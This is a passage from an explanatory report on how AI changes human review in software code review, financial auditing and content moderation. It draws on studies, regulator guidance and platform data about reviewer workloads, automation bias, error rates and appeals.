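If human effort stays the same and AI effort rises to 2.8, output rises by only 24 percent. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26 percent. This example assumes equal weights, but it illustrates why a firm with plenty of AI soon gains more from saving an hour of human work than from buying more AI.

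Faster coding puts pressure on reviewers. Woodruff reports a simulation by Chen and Stratton in which software output rises 58 percent by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and 341 percent if review speeds up as much as coding does. A firm could try to get the larger gain with smaller changes and better tests, which make a real review quicker, or by letting a model approve more changes by itself. Approval time would fall in both cases, so a manager who watched only that number could not tell which had happened.

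Better tools may not be enough to avoid the choice. About 79 percent of the firms had adopted AI review tools, yet people still did most of the reviewing, and in 83 percent of reviews the reviewer already knew the code. Firms cannot quickly hire more reviewers with that knowledge. At the bank, someone who knew the payments code would have been the most likely to remember the card network.

### Why the two kinds of data differ

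The repository studies and the company studies measure partly different things. Duma and colleagues sort pull requests by author, while Chen and Stratton compare entire firms before and after they adopt agents, so their comparison includes code that people still write themselves. A longer queue could slow the review of all code at a firm, even if reviewers gave each agent-written change less attention than a colleague's.

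The obligation to respond probably matters too. Many companies require approval before a change is merged, and its author is a colleague waiting for an answer, so extra code piles up in a queue. Open-source maintainers, however, can ignore a stranger's pull request. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis of rejected agent-written changes in which most rejections came from reviewer abandonment, duplicate pull requests, and failed builds or tests. So the same overload may appear as delays in company data and as unanswered pull requests in public repositories.

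Some projects have responded by putting obligations on contributors. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes open-source policies that generally allow AI assistance but require people to disclose it, take part in the work and take responsibility for the result. Such rules move some of the checking back to the person who started the agent, whose checking takes none of the project maintainers' time.

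The dates also differ, since much of the repository data come from 2025, when teams were still trying out agents, while the November company data run to August 2026. None of these studies separates the explanations. Company ownership alone can't explain the difference, because the team behind OpenAI's product reviews less than many volunteers do. That team has no rule that blocks a change until a person has looked at it.

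According to Quartz (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study combined public GitHub data with internal Microsoft records and also found more code than finished software. The shortage of human time therefore seems common to both settings, even if it appears differently in each.

### How closely do people read?

In AI research, where developers use agents heavily, human reviewers now write far fewer comments per line. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations, comparing early 2024 with the period from late 2025 to mid-2026. By June 2026, human comments per line had fallen to 36 percent of the early 2024 level on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 percent on other changes. The researchers counted only changes that a person had reviewed, and excluded accounts that automatically submit huge numbers of pull requests.

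Yet the share of changes that got a review stayed near 80 percent for those without signs of AI. The share was usually somewhat lower for changes with such signs, but the gap vanished when each contributor was given equal weight. A project that tracked only whether each change was reviewed would have noticed almost no difference.

Over the same period, the typical regular contributor submitted 183 percent more code. Combined with the drop in comments per line, that growth suggests that people wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spread them over nearly three times as much code. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different groups. The larger increase in code may help explain the contrast with Chen and Stratton's firms, where code grew by only 44 percent and reviewers could increase their comments to match.

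Comments per line may have declined for reasons other than less careful reading. AI tools may have removed the small mistakes that people used to comment on, reviewers may now instruct an agent in a private session instead of commenting, or AI may use more lines to do the same thing. Bodkin and colleagues treat the decline as a reason to investigate, and propose audits in which developers must explain their work without AI assistance.

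The drop is harder to explain away for the automated accounts. Forty-two of them merged at least 300 pull requests in some quarter, and the share of their changes that people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30 percent by mid-2026. Among the accounts whose repositories were active throughout, the share was about 40 percent.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations to see how they read code labelled as AI-written. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the original code before October 2021, but labels in two of the files attributed certain passages to a fictional AI tool and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Other participants saw the same passages without a label, so differences in the code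 could not explain the results.

The label made people spend about 15 seconds longer on a 25-line passage, an increase of 60 percent, and about five seconds longer on a complicated six-line one. It made no meaningful difference on very short passages. The eye tracker also measured how far their eyes jumped between points, since shorter jumps suggest closer reading. The label did not change that distance, although many participants said they had read the AI code more thoroughly.

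Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on the labelled code but gave it the same scrutiny. That may be too pessimistic, because they also cite research in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure whether participants found them, so the experiment does not show whether the extra time helped. Participants may have spent some of it reading the prompt, which 14 of them used in their review. Several of those 14 kept looking back and forth to check the code against the prompt.

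What people looked for also depended on how much they trusted AI. Those who trusted it more expected sound logic and looked for untidy code, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. A game developer said that when a person has written something strangely complicated, "there's probably a reason behind it", whereas the same thing from an AI just seems strange. A reviewer at the bank who assumed that people had reasons for the code they wrote might have asked why someone had added the limit that the agent's tidy deletion removed.

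## What has AI changed in financial auditing?

Unlike a code reviewer, who can read every line of a change given enough time, auditors cannot check every transaction of a large company by hand, so they have always vouched for far more than they examined. AI can process every transaction, which should help auditors find more errors, but the partner who signs the audit opinion does not necessarily know more about the accounts as a result.

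### How an audit works

An audit aims to give reasonable assurance, but not certainty, that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to matter to investors. Suppose an audit firm examines the imagined bank's accounts. The auditors first assess the risks, then gather evidence, such as contracts and confirmations from outsiders, and test whether the entries in the books agree with it. Some figures have to be estimated, such as how much of its lending the bank will never get back, and the auditors have to judge whether the estimate is reasonable, often with help from a valuation specialist.

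Senior team members review the juniors' work. The engagement partner, who leads the audit, reviews the most important judgments and decides what opinion the evidence supports. For many audits, someone outside the team must also complete a quality review before the partner signs. Under *ISQM 2*, the international standard on these reviews, that person evaluates the team's significant judgments but does not check whether the whole audit followed the rules.

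Large firms have mostly used AI for work in the earlier steps. According to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025), KPMG uses AI to score millions of entries and flag unusual ones, while Deloitte uses it to review board minutes and analyse complex contracts. Both belong to the Big 4, the four largest accountancy networks. The University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing* describes a system at a German Big 4 firm that finds passages in a company's management report and links them to the legal disclosure requirements. Auditors then review its suggestions.

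The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, covered the country's six largest audit firms. Some had begun using machine learning to search all of a client's journals (the entries in its books) for unusual patterns. When the FRC collected its evidence in 2024, the firms used generative AI only for aids such as chatbots. By March 2026, the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) described firms as adopting generative and agentic AI "at pace".

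The table combines uses that firms have reported with others that regulators or researchers describe as possible or in development.

| Step | What AI can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risk | Summarise board minutes, score entries by how unusual they look | Decide which risks matter |
| Gather evidence | Extract terms from contracts | Decide whether the documents are believable |
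| Test | Choose which entries or contracts people check | Investigate the chosen ones |
| Judge estimates | Produce an independent estimate | Decide whether to challenge the client's figure |
| Review within the team | Search working papers for gaps and inconsistencies | Review the work and its conclusions |
| Review independently | | Evaluate the significant judgments |
| Sign | | Take responsibility for the opinion |

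### What the standards leave to people

The rules are still written for human auditors. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 220* (2021), the UK version of ISA 220 (Revised), makes the engagement partner responsible for directing and supervising the team and reviewing its work. The partner must be "sufficiently and appropriately involved" throughout the audit, and must confirm this before dating the report. Involvement is sufficient if it gives the partner a basis for determining that the significant judgments and conclusions were appropriate.

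The standard's guidance lists over-reliance on automated tools as something that can stop a team from assessing evidence critically, and automation bias as something that can distort auditors' judgment. Its suggested remedies include warning the team, bringing in more experienced people and reviewing some working papers in more depth.

US rules also keep the responsibility with the partner. The acting chair of the US regulator warned in December 2025 that relying too much on AI threatens auditors' scepticism, according to an Accounting Today opinion article, *The AI revolution in accounting is real. So is the new risk*.

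However, ISA 220's duty to supervise whoever did the work has no clear equivalent when software did it. The standard defines the audit team as the individuals who perform audit procedures. If a junior auditor chooses which of the bank's contracts to test, the junior belongs to the team, and someone more experienced must review the choice. If software chooses the same contracts, it counts as a "technological resource". The partner must use the software appropriately, but can ordinarily depend on the firm's process for developing and approving it. The partner must still decide whether the evidence is sufficient, so the software's work still gets some review.

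### What 400 flagged entries can show

Suppose the bank's books contain 1,000,000 entries for the year. An AI tool scores each one by how unusual it looks and flags 400. The auditors investigate all 400, find that 80 are wrong and have the bank correct them. The partner reads only the files on those 400.

The partner can vouch for the 400 entries and confirm that the tool processed the other 999,600, but the 400 files provide very little evidence of how many errors the tool missed in the rest. The table compares a tool that misses few errors with one that also misses the double refunds caused by deleting the 90-day limit. Those entries are wrong because they record refunds the bank did not owe.

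| | Tool misses few errors | Tool misses the double refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries in the books | 100 | 2,000 |
| Wrong entries among the 400 flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong entries among the 999,600 unflagged | 20 | 1,920 |
| Share of wrong entries that the tool flagged | 80% | 4% |
| Chance that 300 random unflagged entries include a wrong one | 0.6% | 44% |
| Chance that 3,000 random unflagged entries include a wrong one | 6% | 99.7% |

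The partner sees the same 80 errors in both cases. The second case is plausible because such tools look for entries that differ from the rest, and each double refund looks like any other refund. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), which works through a hypothetical audit of a retailer, notes that such a tool may also miss transactions that a company consistently posts to unusual accounts, so the audit firm in the example runs fixed rules alongside the AI.

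A random sample of the unflagged entries would help the partner estimate what the tool missed. If the auditors find no errors in the sample, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate among unflagged entries is below a limit of about:

3 ÷ number of entries in the sample

For a clean sample of 300, the limit is about 1 percent, which still allows almost 10,000 wrong entries. A clean sample of 3,000 lowers the limit to about 1,000 wrong entries, which would rule out the second case. The auditors would need a clean sample of about 139,000 to be equally confident that fewer than 20 wrong entries remain. Random sampling is therefore a good way to expose a widespread failure of the tool but a poor way to find a handful of frauds, for which the tool itself may be more useful.

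Sampling also works only if the auditor can recognise a wrong entry. An auditor who compared each refund with the customer's complaint would pass all the double refunds, while one who also checked the card network's records would catch them.

An audit opinion depends less on the number of wrong entries than on the amount of money involved. If the 1,920 double refunds averaged $50, they would total $96,000, which is probably too little to affect the opinion on a bank's accounts. A single false entry of $50 million could matter much more, so auditors need to look at very large entries even if the tool classifies them as normal. The partner would also have other evidence, such as tests of the bank's internal controls. An audit opinion has never guaranteed that every entry is right, although a firm that advertises AI testing of every transaction may give that impression.

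Before AI, auditors didn't read every journal entry either. They often filtered entries by fixed rules based on details such as posting time or value. The fictional firm in the FRC's example found that its new tool usually flagged about as many entries as the old method, or fewer. But the gaps in an AI's scoring are harder to see than those in a rule, which a partner can read, so the example requires the tool to show which features made an entry look unusual.

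Those explanations are useful in the example. The tool flags some journals because their values are uncommon for entries with the same description posted at that time. The auditors find that the values are correct, which suggests that the unflagged journals with that description may be the odd ones. They investigate and find that the retailer had recorded the wrong description, though the transactions were genuine. If they had only cleared the flagged entries, they would have missed the mistake.

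### What counts as sufficient involvement

ISA 220 does not specify how many entries the partner must read. When AI has processed every entry, the significant judgments include whether the tool suits the client, where to set the threshold for flagging, and what evidence covers the entries below it. A sufficiently involved partner should be able to explain what the tool would probably miss at this bank and why the audit would still find it. Even reading all 400 files might not prepare the partner to explain this, though reading 50 and the results of a well-designed sample of the rest might.

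But firms now make many of these choices centrally rather than leaving them to the partner. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) illustrates this with two hypothetical tools. One summarises board minutes to help auditors assess risk. The firm in the example still requires an auditor to read the minutes, because it doubts that current models would be reliable enough without that check.

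The other tool chooses which sales contracts to test:

1. An AI model extracts terms that may indicate risk, such as refunds or bonuses.
2. The model evaluates the terms that need interpretation, and passes a case to an auditor if it is unsure.
3. A separate component calculates a risk score for each contract.
4. Auditors test the contracts that score above a threshold.

No one checks whether the tool classified each contract correctly. The auditors check whether its selection fits what they know about the client, and watch for signs of a wider problem while they test the selected contracts. Specialists at the firm set the weights and the threshold, and test the tool before anyone uses it on an audit. Since people don't normally correct its classifications, the FRC reasons that its performance in those tests is a good proxy for its performance in use. That is reasonable if the client's contracts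 resemble the ones in the tests, but those of a bank with an unwritten arrangement with its card network might not.

Much of the control in this example lies with the people who approve the tool. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept this distant control if those people understood what the tool could do. The guidance also allows a firm to use a tool that makes some mistakes if the risk of a wrong audit opinion is lower than with the alternatives. But it warns that testing a whole population may give less conclusive evidence about each item than traditional testing does, and that firms must not overstate what such testing proves.

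This makes firms' approval processes very important, and the FRC examined them in its 2025 review. All six firms tested whether tools worked as intended before releasing them. But some had no formal written policy, and some older tools had never gone through formal approval. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations or restrictions on the approval form, while others said they covered these in training or guidance. The firms acknowledged that their existing processes might not address the additional risks of AI.

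None of the six firms formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. They mainly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically for licensing, and one firm compared usage with targets. A firm could therefore know that nearly all its teams used a tool without knowing whether they found more misstatements. The review describes the firms in 2024, when they were planning improvements, so their monitoring may be better now.

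Research from outside the firms gives some reason for optimism. Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, used more than 310,000 CVs to identify AI specialists at the 36 largest audit firms. They found that investment in AI improved audit quality and lowered fees, and that firms employed fewer auditors several years later. The study predates today's generative tools, and it measures firms' investment, so a partner can't use it to judge whether a particular tool misses too much.

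### When auditors trust AI too little

Firms cannot simply train auditors to doubt AI more, because auditors sometimes rely on it too little, as Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) found in *Man Versus Machine*. An earlier version of the study, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail. The 170 participants worked at Big 4 firms and had about four years' experience on average. They judged a fictional bank's estimate of its loan losses. Evidence from the auditors' own firm suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. The bank had relied on the two most favourable of three property price indices, while the audit firm had used all three.

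All participants saw the same evidence, but the researchers told some that it came from a human specialist and others that it came from the firm's AI system. The researchers also varied how the bank had reached its estimate. Participants then proposed a correction to the estimate.

| How the bank made its estimate | Average correction, human specialist | Average correction, AI system |
|---|---|---|
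| Applied market data uniformly | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Relied on its loan staff's judgment | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

When the bank's method looked objective, auditors proposed 71 percent of the $28 million if their evidence came from the human specialist and 40 percent if it came from AI. When the bank had relied on its staff's judgment, the gap was small and could have been due to chance. The auditors apparently gave the bank's method too much credit for being systematic, especially when the evidence against it came from AI.

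The result is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers excluded 29 people who answered questions about the case incorrectly. With them included, the evidence that the effect of the AI label depended on the bank's method was no longer statistically significant. Only 4 percent of the participants had used AI on an audit, so auditors who work with it daily may react differently.

Still, the experiment shows that distrusting AI is different from being sceptical. Auditors are supposed to question the client, but those who discounted the AI's evidence became easier on the client. In the terms of the break-even calculation, they came close to a false override, which benefited the bank.

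Later studies suggest that auditors' reactions depend on the kind of AI and on how they feel about their own skills. Gies Business (2025), the University of Illinois's business school, describes research in which accountants and auditors trusted learning algorithms more than static ones, especially when the outcome was hard to predict. In two experiments reported by Gies Business (2026), auditors who felt their AI skills were inadequate defensively discounted good advice from specialists who had used AI. A short self-affirmation exercise, meant to restore their sense of self-worth, reduced this reaction.

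An article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026) by the researchers who ran those two experiments suggests that audit firms may cause the problem by constantly promoting new digital skills. In their experimental setting, auditors who discounted the advice accepted more aggressive estimates from the client. If the researchers are right, telling staff they must master AI or fall behind could weaken the scepticism firms want to protect.

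Clients may be more receptive to AI than auditors are. In an experiment reported by the Wisconsin School of Business, 115 financial executives responded to an auditor's valuation of a patent. Those whose companies used AI moved nearly 20 percent closer to the auditor's figure when it came from an AI system than when it came from a person. Executives at other companies trusted the AI almost as much as a person. An auditor who softens an AI-generated correction because they expect the client to object may therefore be doing so unnecessarily.

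These experiments all concern advice that someone can see and dispute, so they don't show how auditors treat the 999,600 entries that a tool leaves unflagged. The same auditor could easily be too sceptical of an AI's estimate of loan losses and too trusting when it flags no refunds.

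## What has AI changed in content moderation?

However much AI an audit firm uses, a partner still signs one opinion at the end. Large online platforms make millions of moderation decisions a day, many of them without anyone's signature. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers the 630 million records of such decisions that eight large platforms sent to a public EU database in the second half of 2025, about 3.4 million a day.

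### From the rule to the appeal

Suppose a health charity posts a warning that some pills sold in its city contain fentanyl. The post includes the pills' street name and price so that people will recognise them, and a model wrongly classifies it as an advertisement.

| Step | The charity's post | Who usually does this on large platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Write the policy | The rules ban selling drugs | People |
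| Detect | A model picks out the post because of the street name | Mostly AI, plus reports from users |
| Classify | The model labels it a drug sale | Increasingly AI |
| Decide | The system removes it | AI for most removals at TikTok, a mixture elsewhere |
| Notify | The charity gets a message naming the rule | Software, sometimes with an AI assistant to explain |
| Hear the appeal | The charity replies that the post was a warning | AI and people |
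| Revise the policy | The platform adds an exception for warnings | People |

The first and last steps matter because platforms mostly enforce their own rules. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026), 99 percent of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced a platform's terms and conditions, and the rest concerned content reported as illegal.

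### What platforms disclose

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, a platform that restricts a post or an account must give the user a statement of reasons that mentions any use of automated means. The platform must also send these statements to a public database without undue delay. The largest platforms must publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy, broken down by language.

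TikTok automates the most. Social Media Today reports that in the second half of 2025, TikTok's systems handled 93.8 percent of the violating content it acted on in the EU, with no human review, and that TikTok said 97.6 percent of automated decisions were correct. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1 percent of them automatically, according to Social Media Today.

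If 97.6 percent of those automatic removals were also correct, about 2.3 million were wrong. By the break-even rule, having people check every removal would reduce the number of mistakes only if the checkers were more than about 41 times as likely to reverse a wrong removal as a correct one.

Other platforms' figures are harder to interpret. Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the platforms' own transparency reports; the two should agree. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked no database records as fully automated. Pinterest marked 99 percent of its decisions as partly automated, but its report gave very high levels of full automation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, yet supposedly made them on the day the content appeared, a combination the researchers find implausible. The charity could therefore receive a statement of reasons and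 still not know whether a person had looked at its post.

The platforms' error rates also need careful interpretation. Precision is the share of the posts a system acts on that really broke a rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that it finds.

| Platform, second half of 2025 | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
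| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86% | 0.15% |

Facebook's system can miss almost half of all violations and its accuracy can still round to 100 percent, because most posts are harmless. If one post in 1,000 breaks a rule, a system that never removes anything is 99.9 percent accurate. TikTok's recall figure equals its share of automated enforcement, so it probably doesn't measure how many violations the system missed. YouTube's recall figure would mean that its systems find almost no violations, but YouTube reported 99.96 percent recall for advertisements, so the first figure may be counting something different. To measure recall properly, a platform would need people to review a random sample of unflagged posts.

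### Fewer reviewers

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. The change would take several years, and AI would take over only where it consistently did better than existing methods. Meta reported that in early tests the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. People would train and evaluate the systems and keep "a key role" in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

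By June, the change looked faster. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports, citing the Financial Times, that language models had replaced half of all requests for human review. For certain types of content, Meta wanted them to handle nine out of ten by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) covers the same plan, but although the headline says staff, the 90 percent refers to review work.

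Meta says that its language models make 13 percent fewer errors than people and catch 10 percent more violations, but its employees still warn that the rollout is too fast, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta's comparison is relative, so it doesn't include how many errors the models or people make, or how serious those errors are.

Some of the errors have been serious. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that the only way to appeal was often through more AI. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's promise in March of "a key role" for people, although the promise never meant that a person would hear every appeal. In the autumn, Meta restricted Brazilian president Lula's campaign, the US protest coalition No Kings and a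 Senate candidate in Florida. It blamed errors in its systems each time, according to Wallace (2026) in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. These cases don't show that AI makes more mistakes than human moderators did. But a small health charity usually can't get a company's attention through the press the way a presidential campaign can.

TikTok has cut its moderation staff too. According to Social Media Today, it had 6,354 moderators covering the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in its report for the first half of 2026, a fall of 41 percent. The later number was, however, 64 higher than six months before. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) describes cuts in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe. Hutchinson's *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees* (2026) reports that these US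 cuts affected moderators.

AI did not necessarily take all of these jobs. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that TikTok and Meta were turning to AI while also moving some of the work elsewhere. Dismissed TikTok moderators are fighting back. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) calls moderators the platform's "front line" and warns that the cuts are weakening a safeguard.

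### What a person adds to an appeal

EU law allows a platform to remove the charity's post without human involvement. If the charity complains, however, Article 20(6) of the DSA prohibits the platform from deciding the complaint solely by automated means and requires suitably qualified staff to supervise the decision.

Users win appeals often enough to make appealing worthwhile. In the DSA's first two years, platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission. TikTok's claim to be right 97.6 percent of the time can also be true, because mistakes can make up a larger share of appealed decisions than of all decisions. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 24,000 of them wrongly. If 80,000 users appeal, including all 24,000 whose posts were wrongly removed, the platform should reverse 30 percent of the appealed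 decisions.

That makes reviewing appeals a much better use of people's time than checking every removal. If 30 percent of appealed decisions are wrong, a reviewer reduces errors when their catch rate is more than about 2.3 times their false-override rate, compared with 41 times for all removals. An appeal can also supply a fact that the model lacked, such as the charity's reason for naming a price.

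The benefit may disappear if AI prepares the appeal as well. The moderator might see this summary: "User denies selling drugs. Post contains a street name and a price. Recommendation: uphold." The summary is accurate but omits that the account belongs to a health charity. A moderator who opens the account will probably restore the post, but one who reads only the summary has little reason to. People also tend to move towards a suggested answer even when they have the facts. The platform could still say that a member of staff had supervised the decision, but whether that satisfies the law would depend on how much that person actually contributed.

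The 30 percent figure can't measure that contribution because it doesn't separate automated decisions from human ones, or appeals that a person examined from those where a person confirmed a recommendation. A platform could measure it by giving a random half of its moderators the original material without the AI's recommendation, then having specialists check the appeals on which the two groups' reversal rates differ. Meta's support assistant already tells users why the company removed their content and how to appeal, so users too may know their case mainly through an AI's account.

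Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. But they reviewed only about 1,800 disputes, and people who go to this trouble probably have stronger cases than most. The number of disputes is growing, and one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 in the year to March 2026, according to Davies (2026). The European Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta's own system for challenging decisions does not comply with the DSA, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

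### When AI writes and people vote

X divides the work differently in Community Notes, a programme that adds context to misleading posts without removing them. Volunteers propose short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note only if enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, but *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) states that human raters remain "the sole arbiters" of what appears.

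Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, who work on the programme, describe its largest AI writer:

1. A model predicts which posts could earn a helpful note and drops most of the others.
2. Two versions of X's Grok model research the remaining posts and draft notes.
3. Further models reject drafts that volunteers seem unlikely to approve.
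4. Volunteers rate the notes that are left.
5. Another model follows the ratings and deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings.

In June 2026, this AI writer produced 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those shown, while using 22 percent of the volunteers' ratings. From September 2025 to March 2026, all AI writers together had produced only 7.4 percent of notes, according to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), though volunteers rated them helpful at more than double the rate for human-written notes.

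An outside test also favoured AI. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built their own AI note writer and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about ten points higher on a 100-point scale, while right-leaning raters scored AI and human notes almost equally. X nevertheless showed only 13 percent of the AI notes, compared with 18 percent of the human notes. They attribute this partly to timing, since AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, and later notes attract fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher.

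Volunteer raters can like a note that is wrong, but their votes have also blocked some bad ones. Columbia Journalism Review found AI-written notes that were inaccurate or lacked crucial context, including one that assumed Donald Trump's presidency had ended for good in 2021. Volunteers kept the notes it describes from appearing.

But volunteers can vote only on the notes that reach them. In the largest pool of candidate posts, X's AI writer drafted notes for about 76,800 posts in June and submitted notes for about 9,000. Volunteers approved notes on 946. AI had discarded the drafts for 88 percent of the posts before anyone rated them. Among posts in that pool where people had written a note that others found helpful, the first filter had also dropped about a quarter. People can still write a note on any post themselves, which protects against the AI's omissions better than a queue that only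 AI can fill.

That protection depends on people continuing to write notes. In 42 percent of cases where X showed a helpful note, only AI had proposed notes. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI's note and felt no need for another. It could also mean that people are giving up on writing notes. The number of notes shown per day rose 86 percent in the year after AI writers arrived. If X's main writer supplied 52 percent of them, all other writers together supplied roughly 11 percent fewer than before, though the two figures come from different months. Indicator warned that AI could weaken volunteers' incentive to contribute, but it also found that the programme was already declining, so AI may not be the cause.

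Requiring agreement before a note is shown can leave false claims without a note or delay it. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found that in a sample of widely seen false claims about two hurricanes in 2024, only 10 percent received a visible note, after 46 hours on average. AI writers are faster, but training them to predict approval could make them less likely to address disputed claims on which people rarely agree.

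### One setting and a billion posts

A volunteer on X can help decide whether a particular note appears, but X's engineers set the thresholds that determine which drafts volunteers see. Similarly, moderators may control what happens to the charity's post, but not the policy on drugs or the score at which software removes a post.

Suppose a platform receives a billion posts a week, and a model scores each from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break a rule. The platform removes every post scoring above 0.90, then lowers the threshold to 0.88. Assume that one in ten people whose posts it wrongly removes will appeal, and that human reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

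| | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 5,000,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Correctly removed | 4,800,000 | 5,400,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Wrongly removed, then restored on appeal | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Wrongly removed and never restored | 180,000 | 540,000 |

The change affects only one post in 1,000 and lowers precision from the 96 percent Facebook reported to 90 percent, but it reverses the outcome for a million posts a week. A moderator who decides 300 cases a day would need about 15 years to make that many decisions. Hiring more reviewers would not fix this, because the reviewers in the example already make no mistakes. The other 540,000 posts stay down because nobody appeals their removal.

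The lower threshold removes 600,000 more posts that break the rules, along with 400,000 that don't. Whether this is better depends on what the posts contain, since someone could die because a warning about fentanyl was removed or because an advertisement for the pills was left up. The person who chooses the threshold makes that judgment for every user at once. Appeals can inform the choice, but only if someone with the authority to change the threshold notices that reversals have tripled.

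Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that people design the policies, train the AI and monitor its performance. But the company has also been automating reviews of its own products, where one decision can affect every user. In 2025, it planned to have AI do up to 90 percent of its product risk assessments, possibly including those on youth safety and misinformation, according to Particle.news' *Meta to automate 90% of risk assessments and launch AI ad tools*. Meta said that experts would still review novel or complex cases and that its European operations would keep more manual oversight.

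Fortune (2025) reports that Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, thought the process could use some streamlining but warned that if the company pushed automation too far, "the quality of review and the outcomes are going to suffer". The quality of review depends heavily on how Meta identifies the novel cases that should go to experts. A small change to a recommendation system or a removal threshold can look routine, so if AI does the sorting, the experts may never see it.

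## What judgment is left to people, and can they keep the skill for it?

Meta's promise to send novel cases to experts reflects a common expectation that AI will handle routine reviewing and people will supply the judgment. That judgment includes at least three jobs. Someone has to set the standard, such as how readily a platform removes posts that look like drug sales. Someone has to decide hard cases under that standard, such as the health charity's warning about fentanyl. And someone has to notice when the standard no longer fits, perhaps because dealers have started copying the wording of health warnings.

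A person can do one of these jobs well and fail at another. A moderator may decide every appeal correctly under an outdated policy. The bank's engineer could have been good at hard cases and still missed that "does this fix what customers complain about?" was the wrong test for a change to the refund limit.

### Prediction and judgment

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that as AI makes prediction cheaper, demand for human judgment will rise and judgment will become more valuable, because a decision needs both. They define prediction as using the information one has to produce information one lacks, such as the chance that a post advertises drugs. Judgment means working out how much each possible outcome matters.

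The platform that lowered its removal threshold shows the difference. Each week it removed 600,000 more posts that broke the rules and 400,000 more that didn't. That does more good than harm only if

600,000 × harm of leaving up a bad post > 400,000 × harm of removing a good one

or, in other words, if leaving up a bad post is more than two-thirds as bad as removing a good one. A better model would change the two numbers, but someone would still have to compare the two harms.

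Setting the standard fits the economists' definition of judgment well. Deciding hard cases fits it less well, because they often depend on facts. Working out whether an account really belongs to a health charity is prediction in the economists' sense, and AI may do it more reliably than a tired moderator. A model can also learn to predict people's value judgments from their past decisions, although those decisions don't show whether people still want the same thing.

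Anthropic has tested its models on something closer to everyday judgment, using sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments just before a researcher took a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better step. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and its best in April 2026 won 64 percent.

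Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison was not like-for-like, because it chose moments when the researcher could have done better. The judge also came from the same family as the models tested. With 129 moments, chance could move each percentage by about eight points in either direction. The improvement over five months is more informative than the 64 percent.

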